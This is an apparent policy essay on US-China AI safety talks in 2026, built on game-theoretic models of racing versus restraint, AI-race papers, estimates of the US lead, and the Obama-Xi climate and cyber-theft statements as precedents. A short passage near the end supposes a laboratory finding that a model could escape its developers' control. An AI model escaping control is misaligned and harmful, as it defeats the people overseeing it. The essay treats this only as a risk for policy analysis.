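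Singer also wants narrow talks about the most extreme risks. He is more hopeful than he would have been in 2024 because Chinese institutions now study those risks. Shanghai AI Lab ran its own tests for these risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the results were similar to his company's.

Others want the two governments to do more. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, wants agreements that would constrain China's AI development and modestly limit American capabilities. Paul Triolo wants the governments to define red lines in areas such as AI-enabled cyber operations and military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander think both proposals are too ambitious for now.

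Some Chinese scholars would build on leaders' statements more than the Carnegie and Brookings writers would. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University proposes extending the nuclear statement to Britain, France and Russia and taking it to the United Nations, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. He also wants to add detailed rules for assessing and controlling risk. He considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so he thinks the two countries need red lines that both can accept. Sun values the endorsement mainly because officials can turn it into firmer commitments.

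His colleague Xiao Qian takes a position closer to the Americans'. She calls a sweeping framework unrealistic and favours technical exchanges and joint exercises. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also accepts a narrow agenda, but only on reciprocal terms. She says China would not accept "being folded passively into" systems of risk assessment that the US alone defined. That is a problem for Bessent, who wanted to start from American best practices and spread them to the world.

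### What former negotiators expect

Kimmel asked two small groups of experts which topics a government dialogue could handle. One group had seven former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other had six people involved in AI safety and "Track II" talks, which are unofficial meetings between experts. Both groups rated twelve possible topics from 1 to 5 on feasibility, meaning the chance that government talks would make meaningful progress, and on value, meaning the topic's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

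The two groups broadly agreed that the topics were valuable but differed on what was feasible. The former officials put only two topics above 50 percent, which were nuclear risk and using new models to fix vulnerabilities in open-source software. The Track II group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent.

Four areas did best when Kimmel combined feasibility and value:

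- the use of current or near-future models to help make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state actors
- renewed discussion of nuclear risk

Kimmel's thirteen participants, found through professional contacts and referrals, cannot represent a whole profession. Kimmel also did not ask whether a leaders' endorsement would make any topic more feasible. Even so, the pattern is a reason for caution about Ding's argument, because the people who had already negotiated with China, often with their leaders' blessing, expected less from talks than those who had worked mostly outside government. They may be too pessimistic, since their experience came before models could do what Mythos can, but they know how often leaders have permitted talks that led to nothing further.

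### Approval is easy to withdraw

After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended several military and law enforcement dialogues and its climate talks with the US. Kimmel gives this as one of several cases in which a political crisis stopped talks on other matters. The AI Dialogue looks just as exposed, perhaps more so because it depends heavily on Trump and Xi themselves. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they were "never going to have a problem" while both were in charge, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. That compliment is a poor guarantee, because AI will be around much longer than either man.

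Defenders of the signal can reply that experts stay in contact when official approval lapses. Scholars from both countries kept meeting after the Geneva talks stalled, and they proposed both an AI hotline and shared tests for biological risks. Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?* describes a playbook in which such unofficial talks precede and prepare for official commitments.

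The reply is sound but weakens Ding's argument somewhat. If experts could meet without the leaders' approval, and their work helped to produce that approval, the endorsement was partly a result of cooperation rather than its cause. But experts can achieve only so much alone. In one long-running series of meetings, Brookings and Tsinghua participants wrote a glossary of AI terms but could not agree on what "loss of control" meant. Experts also cannot make a ministry adopt their proposals, and leaders' approval could still help with that.

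### Safety talks as a bargaining chip

Once a leader has made AI talks a mark of good relations, the other side can ask for something in return for holding them. The obvious thing for China to ask for is American chips. Singer thinks the US should reject any "chips for safety" deal, as it did in 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander want export controls kept out of the talks altogether. Sheehan agrees and gives the best reason: safety takes years of sustained work, and a government that does it only as a concession will do it badly. He says the US should walk away if China sees safety work only as a concession.

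China may have less interest in such a trade than it had in 2024. Chip controls were absent from the Beijing summit, partly because China's drive for self-sufficiency had made relief from them less urgent, according to MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026).

A quieter bargain is harder to rule out. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. The request is reasonable, but if meetings were frequent, it would give China some say over the timing of American controls. Trump seems to feel this pressure already. American media reported that he had put off tougher chip limits, and on 16 November he told reporters, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there", according to HeadTopics' *Trump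 and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. He was protecting a whole summit, of which AI was a small part. The pressure also had limits, since his Commerce Department announced the new rule on remote access to chips that same day.

Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* notes that some experts have the opposite worry, that tighter controls will antagonise China and endanger the talks. McGuire thinks even an escalation would not rule out cooperation on safety. November partly tested these views. The Shenzhen summit went ahead despite the new rule, but there is still no sign of the Dialogue session due that month. In any case, it will be difficult to keep AI safety and trade apart while the same two officials handle both.

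### Ceremony in place of action

Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, said after the September summit that the relationship had "stabilized at the top without stabilizing underneath". He told the Los Angeles Times, in *A grand display for Xi reveals the limits of Trump's summitry* (2026), that the pageantry mattered because there was so little progress to show. Jeffrey Prescott, writing for the same Carnegie blog as Singer, accused both governments and the AI industry of choosing ceremony over action.

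Kimmel suggests that governments might prefer it that way because they want a positive result to report from a difficult summit, want to look responsible, or want to delay binding rules. The last motive would reverse the effect Ding argues for, since a signal meant to make a treaty unnecessary would instead help prevent one.

That danger was probably small in 2026, since no treaty was in prospect. Sheehan thought an agreement with binding force was out of reach, and McGuire rated China's willingness to make and keep robust commitments as low. The ceremony may have displaced a more modest framework. According to the Los Angeles Times, AI companies and politicians from both parties had asked Trump to negotiate a meaningful one, and he did not.

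Before the September summit, Kimmel hoped the leaders would point to evidence that their teams had followed through on the May announcement. They had just enough evidence to do so, because Bessent and He had held their first session on AI four days earlier. To meet the same standard in Miami, they would need to show that the November session took place or that someone now answers the incident channel.

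## Whether one government can believe another's costless promise

In September, Bessent ruled out a pause in AI development on the grounds that the Chinese would not pause. A promise from Xi would answer that objection only if Bessent believed it, and a line in a summit statement takes almost no effort to write. Game theorists call such a message cheap talk. It changes nobody's payoffs, so it can matter only by changing what one side expects the other to do. Whether that is enough depends on what each side wants.

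### An example with numbers

Suppose the US and China each choose whether to restrain their AI development or race, without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs below are invented, with the American payoff first in each pair.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Let *p* be the probability the US assigns to China showing restraint. On average, restraint is then worth 4*p* to the US, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is at least as good as racing only if 4*p* is at least 2 + *p*, which means *p* must be at least 2/3.

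This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but will restrain itself only if it is confident enough that the other will too. If each government saw a 60 percent chance of the other restraining itself, both would race and get a payoff of 2 instead of the 4 they would get from mutual restraint. A statement that raised both estimates to 70 percent would lead both to restrain themselves, even without legal force.

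If the payoff of racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 2 + 3*p* and restraint is still worth 4*p*. The two would be equal only at *p* = 2, which is impossible for a probability. Racing is therefore better whatever the US believes about China, even though both countries still prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not help, because even if the US were certain of Chinese restraint, it would get 5 from racing and only 4 from restraint. Restraint would become the better choice only if something changed the payoffs, such as a penalty for racing.

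The confidence the US needs in Chinese restraint rises quickly as racing alone becomes more valuable. If racing alone is worth 3.5, the US must be 80 percent sure that China will hold back, and at 4 it must be certain. The US needs less confidence when a race between the two is more dangerous for both. If the danger makes that race worth only 1 to each, and racing alone is still worth 3, a 50 percent chance of Chinese restraint is enough.

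### Aumann's objection

The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that talk may fail in the assurance game as well as in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the US has decided to race because it doubts China. It would still prefer that China show restraint, since its own payoff would then be 3 instead of 2. So it will promise restraint just as an honest US would, and China learns nothing from the promise.

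*Language and Coordination Games* (Lo 2007) distinguishes two tests for whether to believe a promise. The economist Joseph Farrell had suggested that people should believe a promise if it is self-committing, meaning that a speaker who expects to be believed would then want to keep it. The American promise passes this test, because if China restrains, the US gets 4 by restraining and only 3 by racing. Aumann also wanted the promise to be self-signalling, meaning that only a speaker who intended to keep it would want to be believed. The American promise fails this test, because the US would want China to believe it even if the US planned to race.

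Farrell and another economist, Matthew Rabin, accepted this logic but suspected that talk would work anyway, according to *Pre-Play Communications and Credibility*, an early version of an experimental paper by Gary Charness. They have a decent argument, because a government that was sure of being believed would have no reason to lie when lying would lower its payoff by a point. Only a government that expects disbelief would promise restraint and then race, on the off chance that the promise works. Aumann's objection is therefore strongest where trust is already poor, as it is between the US and China.

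The experiments tend to support Farrell and Rabin, with a large qualification. In Charness (2000), *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, one player sent the other a message about what he or she would do in a game of Aumann's type. Messages worked well when the sender wrote them before choosing a move, but did little good when the sender chose first. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, also found that messages moved players towards the better outcome, but less reliably in games with the feature Aumann worried about, where each player gains from the other's cooperation regardless of his or her own plans.

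Charness's result about timing casts some doubt on the 2026 statements. Both countries had been racing for years before their presidents said anything together about restraint, so an observer in either capital has good reason to think the other country chose its course before it spoke. But laboratory players are a poor stand-in for governments, which have histories, can question each other for months, and have far more to lose if they are wrong.

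Aumann's test helps sort the items on the AI Dialogue's agenda. If the two sides agree on which office will answer the incident channel and what a report should look like, neither gains by misleading the other, so the agreement needs no further support. A promise to report one's own incidents is harder to believe, because a government that planned to hide its accidents would still want to hear about the other side's.

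### How far a statement should move belief

A doubtful promise can still carry some information. Suppose the US thinks it equally likely that China would restrain if it could count on the US and that China would race regardless. A China of the restraining kind makes the statement 90 percent of the time, and a China of the racing kind makes it with probability *q*. After hearing the statement, the US should put the chance that China would restrain at

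0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × *q*) = 0.9 / (0.9 + *q*).

This reaches the required 2/3 only if *q* is at most 0.45, which means a racing government must be no more than half as likely to make the statement as a restraining one. If both kinds are equally likely to make it, the US estimate stays at 50 percent and the US should race.

How persuasive a statement must be depends on how likely the US already thinks China is to cooperate. If the US began at 65 percent, it could accept a statement that racing governments make 83 percent of the time, because it needs only a small increase in confidence. If it began at 40 percent, it would need a statement that they make no more than 30 percent of the time. Such statements therefore help most when governments already nearly trust each other. Silence can also be more informative than a statement. If racing governments make the statement 45 percent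 of the time (*q* = 0.45), China's silence would lower the American estimate to about 15 percent.

It seems that a government that meant to race would almost always have endorsed the 2026 statements. Trump agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel in September while saying he would not put on the brakes, so openly intending to race did not stop him from endorsing them. Nearly any head of government would also call, as Xi did, for AI to remain under human control. Repeating such statements at three summits adds little, because a racing government would repeat them too. A statement that named a limit would be more informative, even with no more legal force, because a racing government would hate to sign it.

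### What would make a statement costly

If a costless statement is weak evidence, a government can try to make it more believable by accepting a loss. In a 1997 article on how leaders make threats believable, the political scientist James Fearon described two ways to do this. A leader can sink costs by giving up something now that he cannot recover whatever happens later, as when a country mobilises its army. Or he can tie his own hands by ensuring that he will suffer later if he breaks his word, for example by making a public pledge that voters would punish him for abandoning. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, but this carries a greater risk of war because a leader may be unable to back down.

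Promises of restraint work slightly differently, because an up-front sacrifice can't always show whether a government is honest. In the example, an honest US gains 2 if China believes it, because its payoff rises from 2 to 4. A US that races out of fear gains only 1 from being believed, so only the honest government would make an up-front sacrifice of 1.5. But a US that gets 5 from racing while China holds back gains 3 from being believed. Any sacrifice large enough to deter that government would also deter the honest one.

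Sunk costs thus fail to reveal the rival that a government most needs to detect. A penalty that falls only on a government that races works better. If the penalty is larger than 3, it removes the gain from racing, and an honest government avoids it as long as the other side also keeps its word. If the other side cheats, the honest government must either race and incur the penalty or restrain itself alone.

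Andrew Kydd, another political scientist, applied costly signals to reassurance, which means showing that one is not a threat. In his model, the two sides play a small round before a large one. To be convincing, a concession in the small round must be large enough that a hostile government would not make it just to cheat in the large round, but small enough that an honest government would dare to make it. The American and Soviet cuts in short-range nuclear weapons in 1991 may be an example.

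The easiest way to hold a president to a promise on AI would be to make the promise precise. Bessent's rule on military decisions is too vague for anyone to punish Trump for breaking it. If Trump turned the rule into a published order to the Pentagon, he or a successor would at least have to reverse it in public, which some American voters might mind. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, whose model of an AI race is discussed below, cite a poll in which 64 percent of Americans said superintelligence should wait until it is demonstrably safe, though people who tell a pollster this may not vote on it. Xi has no election to lose, so a public pledge probably constrains him less.

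A concession of the kind Kydd describes might be for each government to have its leading company delay one large training run by a month, in a way the other side could see. If the American lead is about three months, the delay would put a third of it at risk, which is significant but not ruinous. Relaxing export controls on chips would also be a sacrifice for the US, but it would be an odd signal of restraint, because American companies could go on racing as before. It would address a different Chinese concern, that American talk of safety may be a trap to hold China back.

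The 2026 statements carried some political risk for Trump, who has campaigned against any global control of AI. Even a modest dialogue with Beijing exposed him to some criticism at home. But the American actions that required more sacrifice that autumn suggested less willingness to cooperate. The November rule on remote access to chips cost the businesses that rent them out some money and put some strain on relations with Beijing. A Chinese official trying to work out American intentions would reasonably give that rule more weight than anything Trump said at dinner.

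### Which game AI is

Trump's and Bessent's remarks imply different incentives to cooperate. Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Anews' *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China* (2026). If he means it, he would rather race while China holds back than have both countries hold back, so no promise from Xi should make him slow down. Bessent's complaint that the Chinese won't pause at least leaves open that he would want the US to pause if they did.

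Researchers divide along much the same line. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. In its model, each country's security equals its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, and safety work slows capability down, so each country does as little of it as it can. The model produces this result because it leaves the risk of disaster out of what each country is trying to maximise. The paper justifies the omission on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, whereas misaligned AI is a future one. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) includes the danger from misaligned AI in the payoffs. It ranks the outcomes for each country, from best to worst, as mutual restraint, racing alone, a mutual race and restraining alone, which is the same order as in the first example (4, 3, 2 and 0). Neither paper's argument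 can settle the disagreement, because each assumes the payoffs that produce its answer.

In the laboratory game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), unsafe development earns more points in every round, whatever the other player does. Two players who are always unsafe also earn more per round than two who are always safe, but they build up a risk of losing everything. Over the whole game, two safe players expect 59 points each, while two unsafe players expect 68 multiplied by their chance of survival. Mutual safety is therefore better once the risk exceeds about 13 percent. A government that judges AI policy quarter by quarter would see the short-term gains from racing but not the accumulating risk.

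*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose whether to pause or race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans at nearly all economically relevant work. If the winner raced, there is a 15 percent chance that it loses control and ruins both states. The type of game depends on how bad that catastrophe would be. When the states are level, the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about what superintelligence requires, a race is inevitable in the model if the harm from a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe victory. Above about 8.9 times, each state would pause even if the other raced. A leaders' signal could work in the wide range between these thresholds, where the states are in an assurance game and each prefers to pause if the other does.

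Under these formulas, a modest lead makes a mutual pause harder to hold than exact parity does, because a follower that would probably lose a slow race has more to gain from a sprint. A state with a modest lead (0.1 on the model's scale) would join a pause once the cost of catastrophe reached 0.4, but the follower would not join until it reached 2.8. Roussel and colleagues, by contrast, describe racing as most tempting near parity. Bessent worries about whether the US can trust China to pause. In this model China, as the follower, is indeed harder to persuade, and American promises alone might not be enough.

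### When each side can see and respond

Real governments choose more than once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two AI companies that can change speed at any time, and they think the results may also apply to the US and China. In their model, safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the more capable company gets ahead of that research, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits.

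The outcome depends on how that risk compares with two cutoffs, (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, where *α* is the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits, *β* is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and *g* is the speed of safety research as a share of full racing speed. Below the lower cutoff, the companies cannot sustain restraint. Above the upper one, an endless race is no longer stable. Between the two, both racing and keeping pace with safety research are stable, so each company does what it expects the other to do.

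In one illustration, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is 0.5, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. If safety research ran at 0.9 of racing speed, the cutoffs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and a far smaller risk would be enough to make restraint stable. This supports Sheehan's case for each country improving its own safety methods first, since better methods could make a later promise easier to keep. But even when safety research runs almost at racing speed, the bad outcome, a race, is still stable at some levels of risk.

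A costless promise becomes more believable in this setting because a company that breaks it can expect its rival to start racing too. This threat works only if the rival notices in time. When companies delay releasing new models, one that cheats can build a lead before anyone reacts. Fudenberg and Koh find that, at intermediate levels of risk, companies then continue to show restraint only if the delay is short enough.

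By contrast, an older paper, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice*, found that disaster becomes more likely when competitors know more about each other's progress. The two results are compatible. In the older model, each competitor chooses its level of safety only once, so learning that a rival is close only gives it a reason to cut corners. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can use the same information to detect cheating and respond. Exchanging information about progress would therefore be more useful after the US and China had agreed on some limit than before, when it might just speed both of them up.

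### How far ahead the United States is

Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the US led China in AI "by a lot", Republic World's *'Goodbye AI, Hello Super Intelligence'* reports. He had said the same several times in January, when PolitiFact's *Is the U.S. 'leading China by a lot' in AI?* checked the claim and found that experts measured the lead in months. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had put it at three to six months. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said six months, and Sheehan thought a Chinese company usually matched the best new American model after six to 18 months.

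The most recent measurement is lower than most of these. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes the best downloadable model and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a capability index. On 3 December, the best downloadable model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi came out on 4 November, and it will grow by a day each day until a better downloadable model appears.

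Three months is probably near the bottom of the plausible range. Raschka compares only publicly available models, and laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The estimate also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests whose questions developers could not see. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put China six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Volz and Metz (2026), in *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge*, give around six months as the general view of Western experts. These estimates suggest a real American lead, but only the upper ends of Sheehan's and Amodei's ranges would justify calling it a year.

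A longer lead should make the US more willing to risk restraint. If it could slow down for a few months and still be ahead, its payoff from restraining alone might rise from 0 to 1. It would then need to think China only 50 percent likely to restrain, down from 67 percent. With a three-month lead, a three-month pause that China ignored could erase the lead entirely. Trump draws the opposite conclusion from his own estimate, treating the size of the lead as a reason to keep going.

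China might also lose some speed if the US slowed down. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the US advantage in computing power would normally produce a lead of about 13 months. Chinese developers make up roughly half of that lead by training their models on the outputs of American ones. If that is right, China would gain less than it seems from continuing to race alone, because its developers would have fewer new American models to learn from. China's embassy has rejected as unfounded accusations that Moonshot, Kimi's developer, trained on American models' outputs.

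How dangerous the leaders think AI is matters as much as the lead. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly recognise the risk of losing control, citing the safety institutes that Britain, the US and other countries began setting up in November 2023. Trump's recent remarks fit badly with this. Anews reports that he blamed "a lot of negative forces" for exaggerating the risks. In Shenzhen he called the technology "almost completely good", though he said some bad elements needed careful management, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026).

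A promise from Xi would not change that view, but evidence might. If a Chinese laboratory found that a model could escape its developers' control and an American laboratory repeated the test with the same result, the Americans would not have to trust the Chinese to accept the finding. A country that races alone also faces that danger, so strong enough evidence of it could lower the value of racing alone from 5 to 3. This would turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Until then, it would not matter much whether Trump believed Xi's promise.

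## Two statements by Obama and Xi: climate in 2014 and cyber theft in 2015

Barack Obama and Xi Jinping made two joint statements whose results can now be judged. In Beijing in November 2014, they announced targets for their countries' greenhouse gas emissions. In Washington in September 2015, they promised that neither government would hack into companies to steal secrets for its own firms. Neither statement was a treaty, but the climate statement helped lead to a partly binding international agreement. The cyber promise remained a political commitment.

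### The climate targets

The White House's *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change* (2014) gives targets for both countries. The US "intends" to cut its emissions by 26 to 28 percent from their 2005 level by 2025. China intends its carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030, or earlier if possible, and to get around 20 percent of its primary energy from non-fossil sources by 2030. The word "intends" makes these political commitments rather than legal ones. The targets are still unusually precise for a leaders' statement, so anyone with good energy statistics can tell roughly whether a country has met them.

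Obama and Xi said they would work towards "a protocol, another legal instrument or an agreed outcome with legal force" at the UN climate conference in Paris a year later, so they were not offering the announcement as a substitute for a treaty. They also said they hoped their targets would inspire other countries to announce their own.

An earlier binding agreement had failed in the US largely because of China. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emissions limits only for developed countries. The Senate had voted 95 to 0 that summer against any deal that left developing countries out. Todd Stern, Obama's chief climate negotiator, recalled in Georgetown University's podcast interview *Todd Stern* (2019) that Kyoto was "dead on arrival" in the US. Much like Bessent on pausing AI, the senators objected that the US should not hold back if China would not.

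At the Copenhagen conference in 2009, developing countries refused to accept binding targets, and the US would not accept them unless China did. The Danish hosts proposed starting with political commitments. Even this proposal nearly failed before Obama walked uninvited into a meeting of the Chinese, Indian, Brazilian and South African leaders. He left with China's agreement to some international review of developing countries' reports on their emissions.

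### Nine months of secret talks

Stern's staff suggested a joint announcement in early 2014, after Secretary of State John Kerry asked what the two countries should do next on climate. Stern liked the idea but doubted that China would agree, because it had to protect its position among developing countries. He and Kerry raised the idea in Beijing in February.

Obama's adviser John Podesta recalled in the South China Morning Post's *How a deal was sealed* that Chinese officials found the idea interesting but were not eager. In March Obama wrote privately to Xi, who was still noncommittal when they met in The Hague later that month. The Irrawaddy cites American officials who said China did not signal that it wanted to proceed until September, when the vice-premier Zhang Gaoli brought Obama a message from Xi to get it done. All of this comes from the American side, which had an obvious interest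 in saying that Obama's persistence won over a reluctant Xi.

Each government chose its own target but had to be comfortable enough with the other's to announce the two together. Stern said the Americans would not have wanted Obama to embrace a weak Chinese target in public, and the Chinese had the same concern. This gave each side some influence over the other without formal bargaining. Kelly Sims Gallagher, who advised the Obama administration, told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations that earlier climate talks, in which countries told each other what their targets should be, had not worked very well.

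Preparation for the 2014 climate statement was much more thorough than any published account shows for the 2026 AI statements. American officials did extensive technical work on which emissions cuts were feasible before they argued about which to promise. Stern and his Chinese counterpart, Xie Zhenhua, had known each other for five years and visited each other's home towns. Their governments already had a joint working group on clean energy, and in 2013 Obama and Xi had agreed to control a class of potent industrial greenhouse gases called HFCs.

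### What the announcement did for Paris

The Paris Agreement, which nearly 200 countries adopted in December 2015, legally requires each country to submit a climate target, replace it every five years, report its emissions and let experts review the report. Countries have no legal duty to hit their targets, and the committee that oversees compliance cannot punish them.

That division suited both governments. Obama joined without asking the Senate. Mitch McConnell, then the incoming majority leader, had called the 2014 deal an "unrealistic plan" (Chicago Sun-Times, *U.S., China unveil climate change pact*, 2014). When a Climate One interviewer asked whether China would join a legally binding treaty, Stern replied that he had been about to say yes until he heard the words "legally binding".

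The 2014 announcement had some influence on the wording of the Paris Agreement. Under the UN climate convention, countries have "common but differentiated responsibilities", and developing countries had long taken this to mean that only rich countries must accept limits. Obama and Xi added the phrase "in light of different national circumstances", which allows a country's responsibilities to grow as it becomes richer. The Paris Agreement has almost the same words. UN negotiators had already adopted the method of letting each country choose its own target in Warsaw in 2013, and Obama and Xi showed that the two largest emitters would use it.

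It is harder to tell whether they moved other countries. Obama said in 2015 that the announcement had encouraged others "to step up as well", according to the White House's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015). A speaker introducing Stern at Brookings (2015) said it had "transformed the global landscape". Stern wrote that the two presidents had "tied the two sides' fortunes together", as quoted in RealClearWire's *Stern's Climate Lesson for the Trump Administration* (2024). These are the judgements of people who made the deal or were celebrating it. Harvard Law School's profile of Stern, *Architect of the Breakthrough*, describes the deal more modestly, as one step among many layers of negotiation.

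More than 180 countries had submitted climate targets by the time of the Paris conference, but the timing doesn't show whether the 2014 announcement prompted them. The Warsaw decision had already asked countries for targets, and the European Union had settled its own three weeks before Obama and Xi spoke. The announcement probably mattered most to large developing countries, which could no longer point to China as a reason to refuse.

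There is better evidence that the two presidents brought the Paris Agreement into force early. It needed at least 55 countries producing at least 55 percent of the world's emissions to join. The US and China accounted for about 38 percent, and they joined together in September 2016. By then they had issued two more joint statements, beginning with the White House's *U.S.-China Joint Presidential Statement on Climate Change* (2015). China-US Focus' *The Path to Paris* (2021) credits these statements with a significant part in the early start. The agreement took effect on 4 November 2016, four days before Americans elected Donald Trump.

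### Emissions, and two American exits

The announcement may have changed China's emissions very little. The White House's *FACT SHEET* on the deal said the US expected China's emissions to peak before 2030 because of its economic reforms and its plans to reduce air pollution, both of which Chinese leaders wanted anyway. The target of 20 percent non-fossil energy by 2030 extended China's existing target of 15 percent by 2020, and China had almost reached 20 percent by 2024. Its emissions were roughly flat for a few years around 2014 and then rose again, which fits the slump and recovery of its heavy industry better than the effect of a promise. A public target may still have helped Chinese officials who wanted faster change, but such an effect is hard to find in national statistics.

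US emissions have also followed the promise only loosely. By 2024 they were about a fifth below their 2005 level, well short of the 26 percent cut promised for 2025. Trump cancelled the Clean Power Plan, Obama's main rule for power stations. But Stern said in NewsChina's *Cooler Relations (I)* that the power sector met the plan's goal anyway because the economy was already moving in that direction.

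Trump announced in June 2017 that the US would leave the Paris Agreement. The agreement had entered into force early, in November 2016, and no party could give notice of withdrawal until three years after that. Withdrawal then took another year, so the US remained a party until November 2020. The agreement's binding rules delayed the US exit, but Trump dismantled federal climate policy while the US was still a party, since nothing in the agreement obliged him to keep it.

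China reaffirmed its targets after Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. Thousands of American mayors, governors, companies and universities pledged to keep working toward its goals without the federal government. When Joe Biden rejoined the agreement, the two countries could return to it and its reporting system. In 2021 they issued a joint declaration in Glasgow that covered methane and forests, as Carbon Brief reported. Two years later they said their 2035 targets would cover the whole economy and all greenhouse gases, according to Dialogue Earth.

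Trump began a second withdrawal from the Paris Agreement on his first day back in office in January 2025. Stern had predicted this the previous November and expected climate cooperation to continue only among states, cities and former officials. A change of American president has now twice interrupted climate cooperation between the two governments. China also suspended the talks for about three months in 2022 over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. Most of the policies that continued through both withdrawals had supporters in each country who wanted them for other reasons.

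### The promise on cyber theft

On 25 September 2015, Obama and Xi made a narrower promise at the White House. According to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) on the visit, "neither country's government will conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" with the intent of giving companies a competitive advantage. Both presidents stated this at the same news conference, so neither could later claim that the other had misreported him.

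The promise still allowed spying for military or political reasons, and a company that makes aircraft parts has both military and commercial secrets. The word "knowingly" also let either government blame hackers it did not control. According to Obama, Xi told him that he could not guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people, and Obama accepted the point.

The promise also placed very different demands on the two countries. Obama said the US did not engage in commercial cyber espionage, so by his account only China had to change what it was doing.

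The two governments set up a ministerial dialogue to support the promise and named the agencies that would take part. They set a deadline for the first meeting and agreed to meet twice a year after that. They also agreed on a hotline for when one side thought the other was responding badly to a request for help, but neither side gained a right to inspect anything. When the US homeland security secretary missed the second round in June 2016 because of a mass shooting in Orlando, China still sent senior officials, as Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported.

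### Indictments and the threat of sanctions

The US had pressed China for more than two years before Xi made this promise. In February 2013 the American security company Mandiant published a report that blamed a unit of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, for years of theft from companies. Obama raised the subject with Xi that June, but his position was awkward because Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, had just revealed how extensively the US itself spied online.

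In May 2014 the US Justice Department indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking companies including U.S. Steel, Alcoa and Westinghouse. It was the first time the US had charged foreign government personnel with commercial hacking. China warned that the charges would endanger cooperation, and the officers were unlikely to stand trial. In April 2015 Obama signed an order allowing him to freeze the property of hackers and of companies that profited from stolen secrets. By late August newspapers were reporting that he was preparing to use it against Chinese companies.

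Nine days before the promise, Obama called the theft "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. Sanctions at that point would have spoiled Xi's first state visit to Washington. Segal and Laskai, in *A New Old Threat*, a brief for the Council on Foreign Relations, say China sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's most senior officials, to negotiate a way out.

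Obama kept the threat of sanctions in place after Xi made his promise. He asked at the news conference, "are words followed by actions?", and said he could still impose sanctions for past and future hacking. Any success of the promise is therefore partly due to that threat.

### What FireEye counted

The best-known evidence on compliance is *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by FireEye, the American security company that owned Mandiant. *Redline Drawn* reviewed the activity of 72 groups that FireEye believed were based in China or worked for Chinese interests. It identified 262 compromises (cases in which a group entered a victim's network from outside) between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 on the networks of American organisations and 80 elsewhere. The data came from FireEye's investigations for clients and from the software it sold them.

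FireEye's monthly count of active compromises fell by over 90 percent, from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). But the decline began in the middle of 2014, shortly after the indictments and more than a year before the promise. Another sharp drop came in the summer of 2015, before Xi's visit, and FireEye thought China might have arranged it to avoid bad publicity. FireEye concluded that the promise was one point in a series of changes that had been under way for years.

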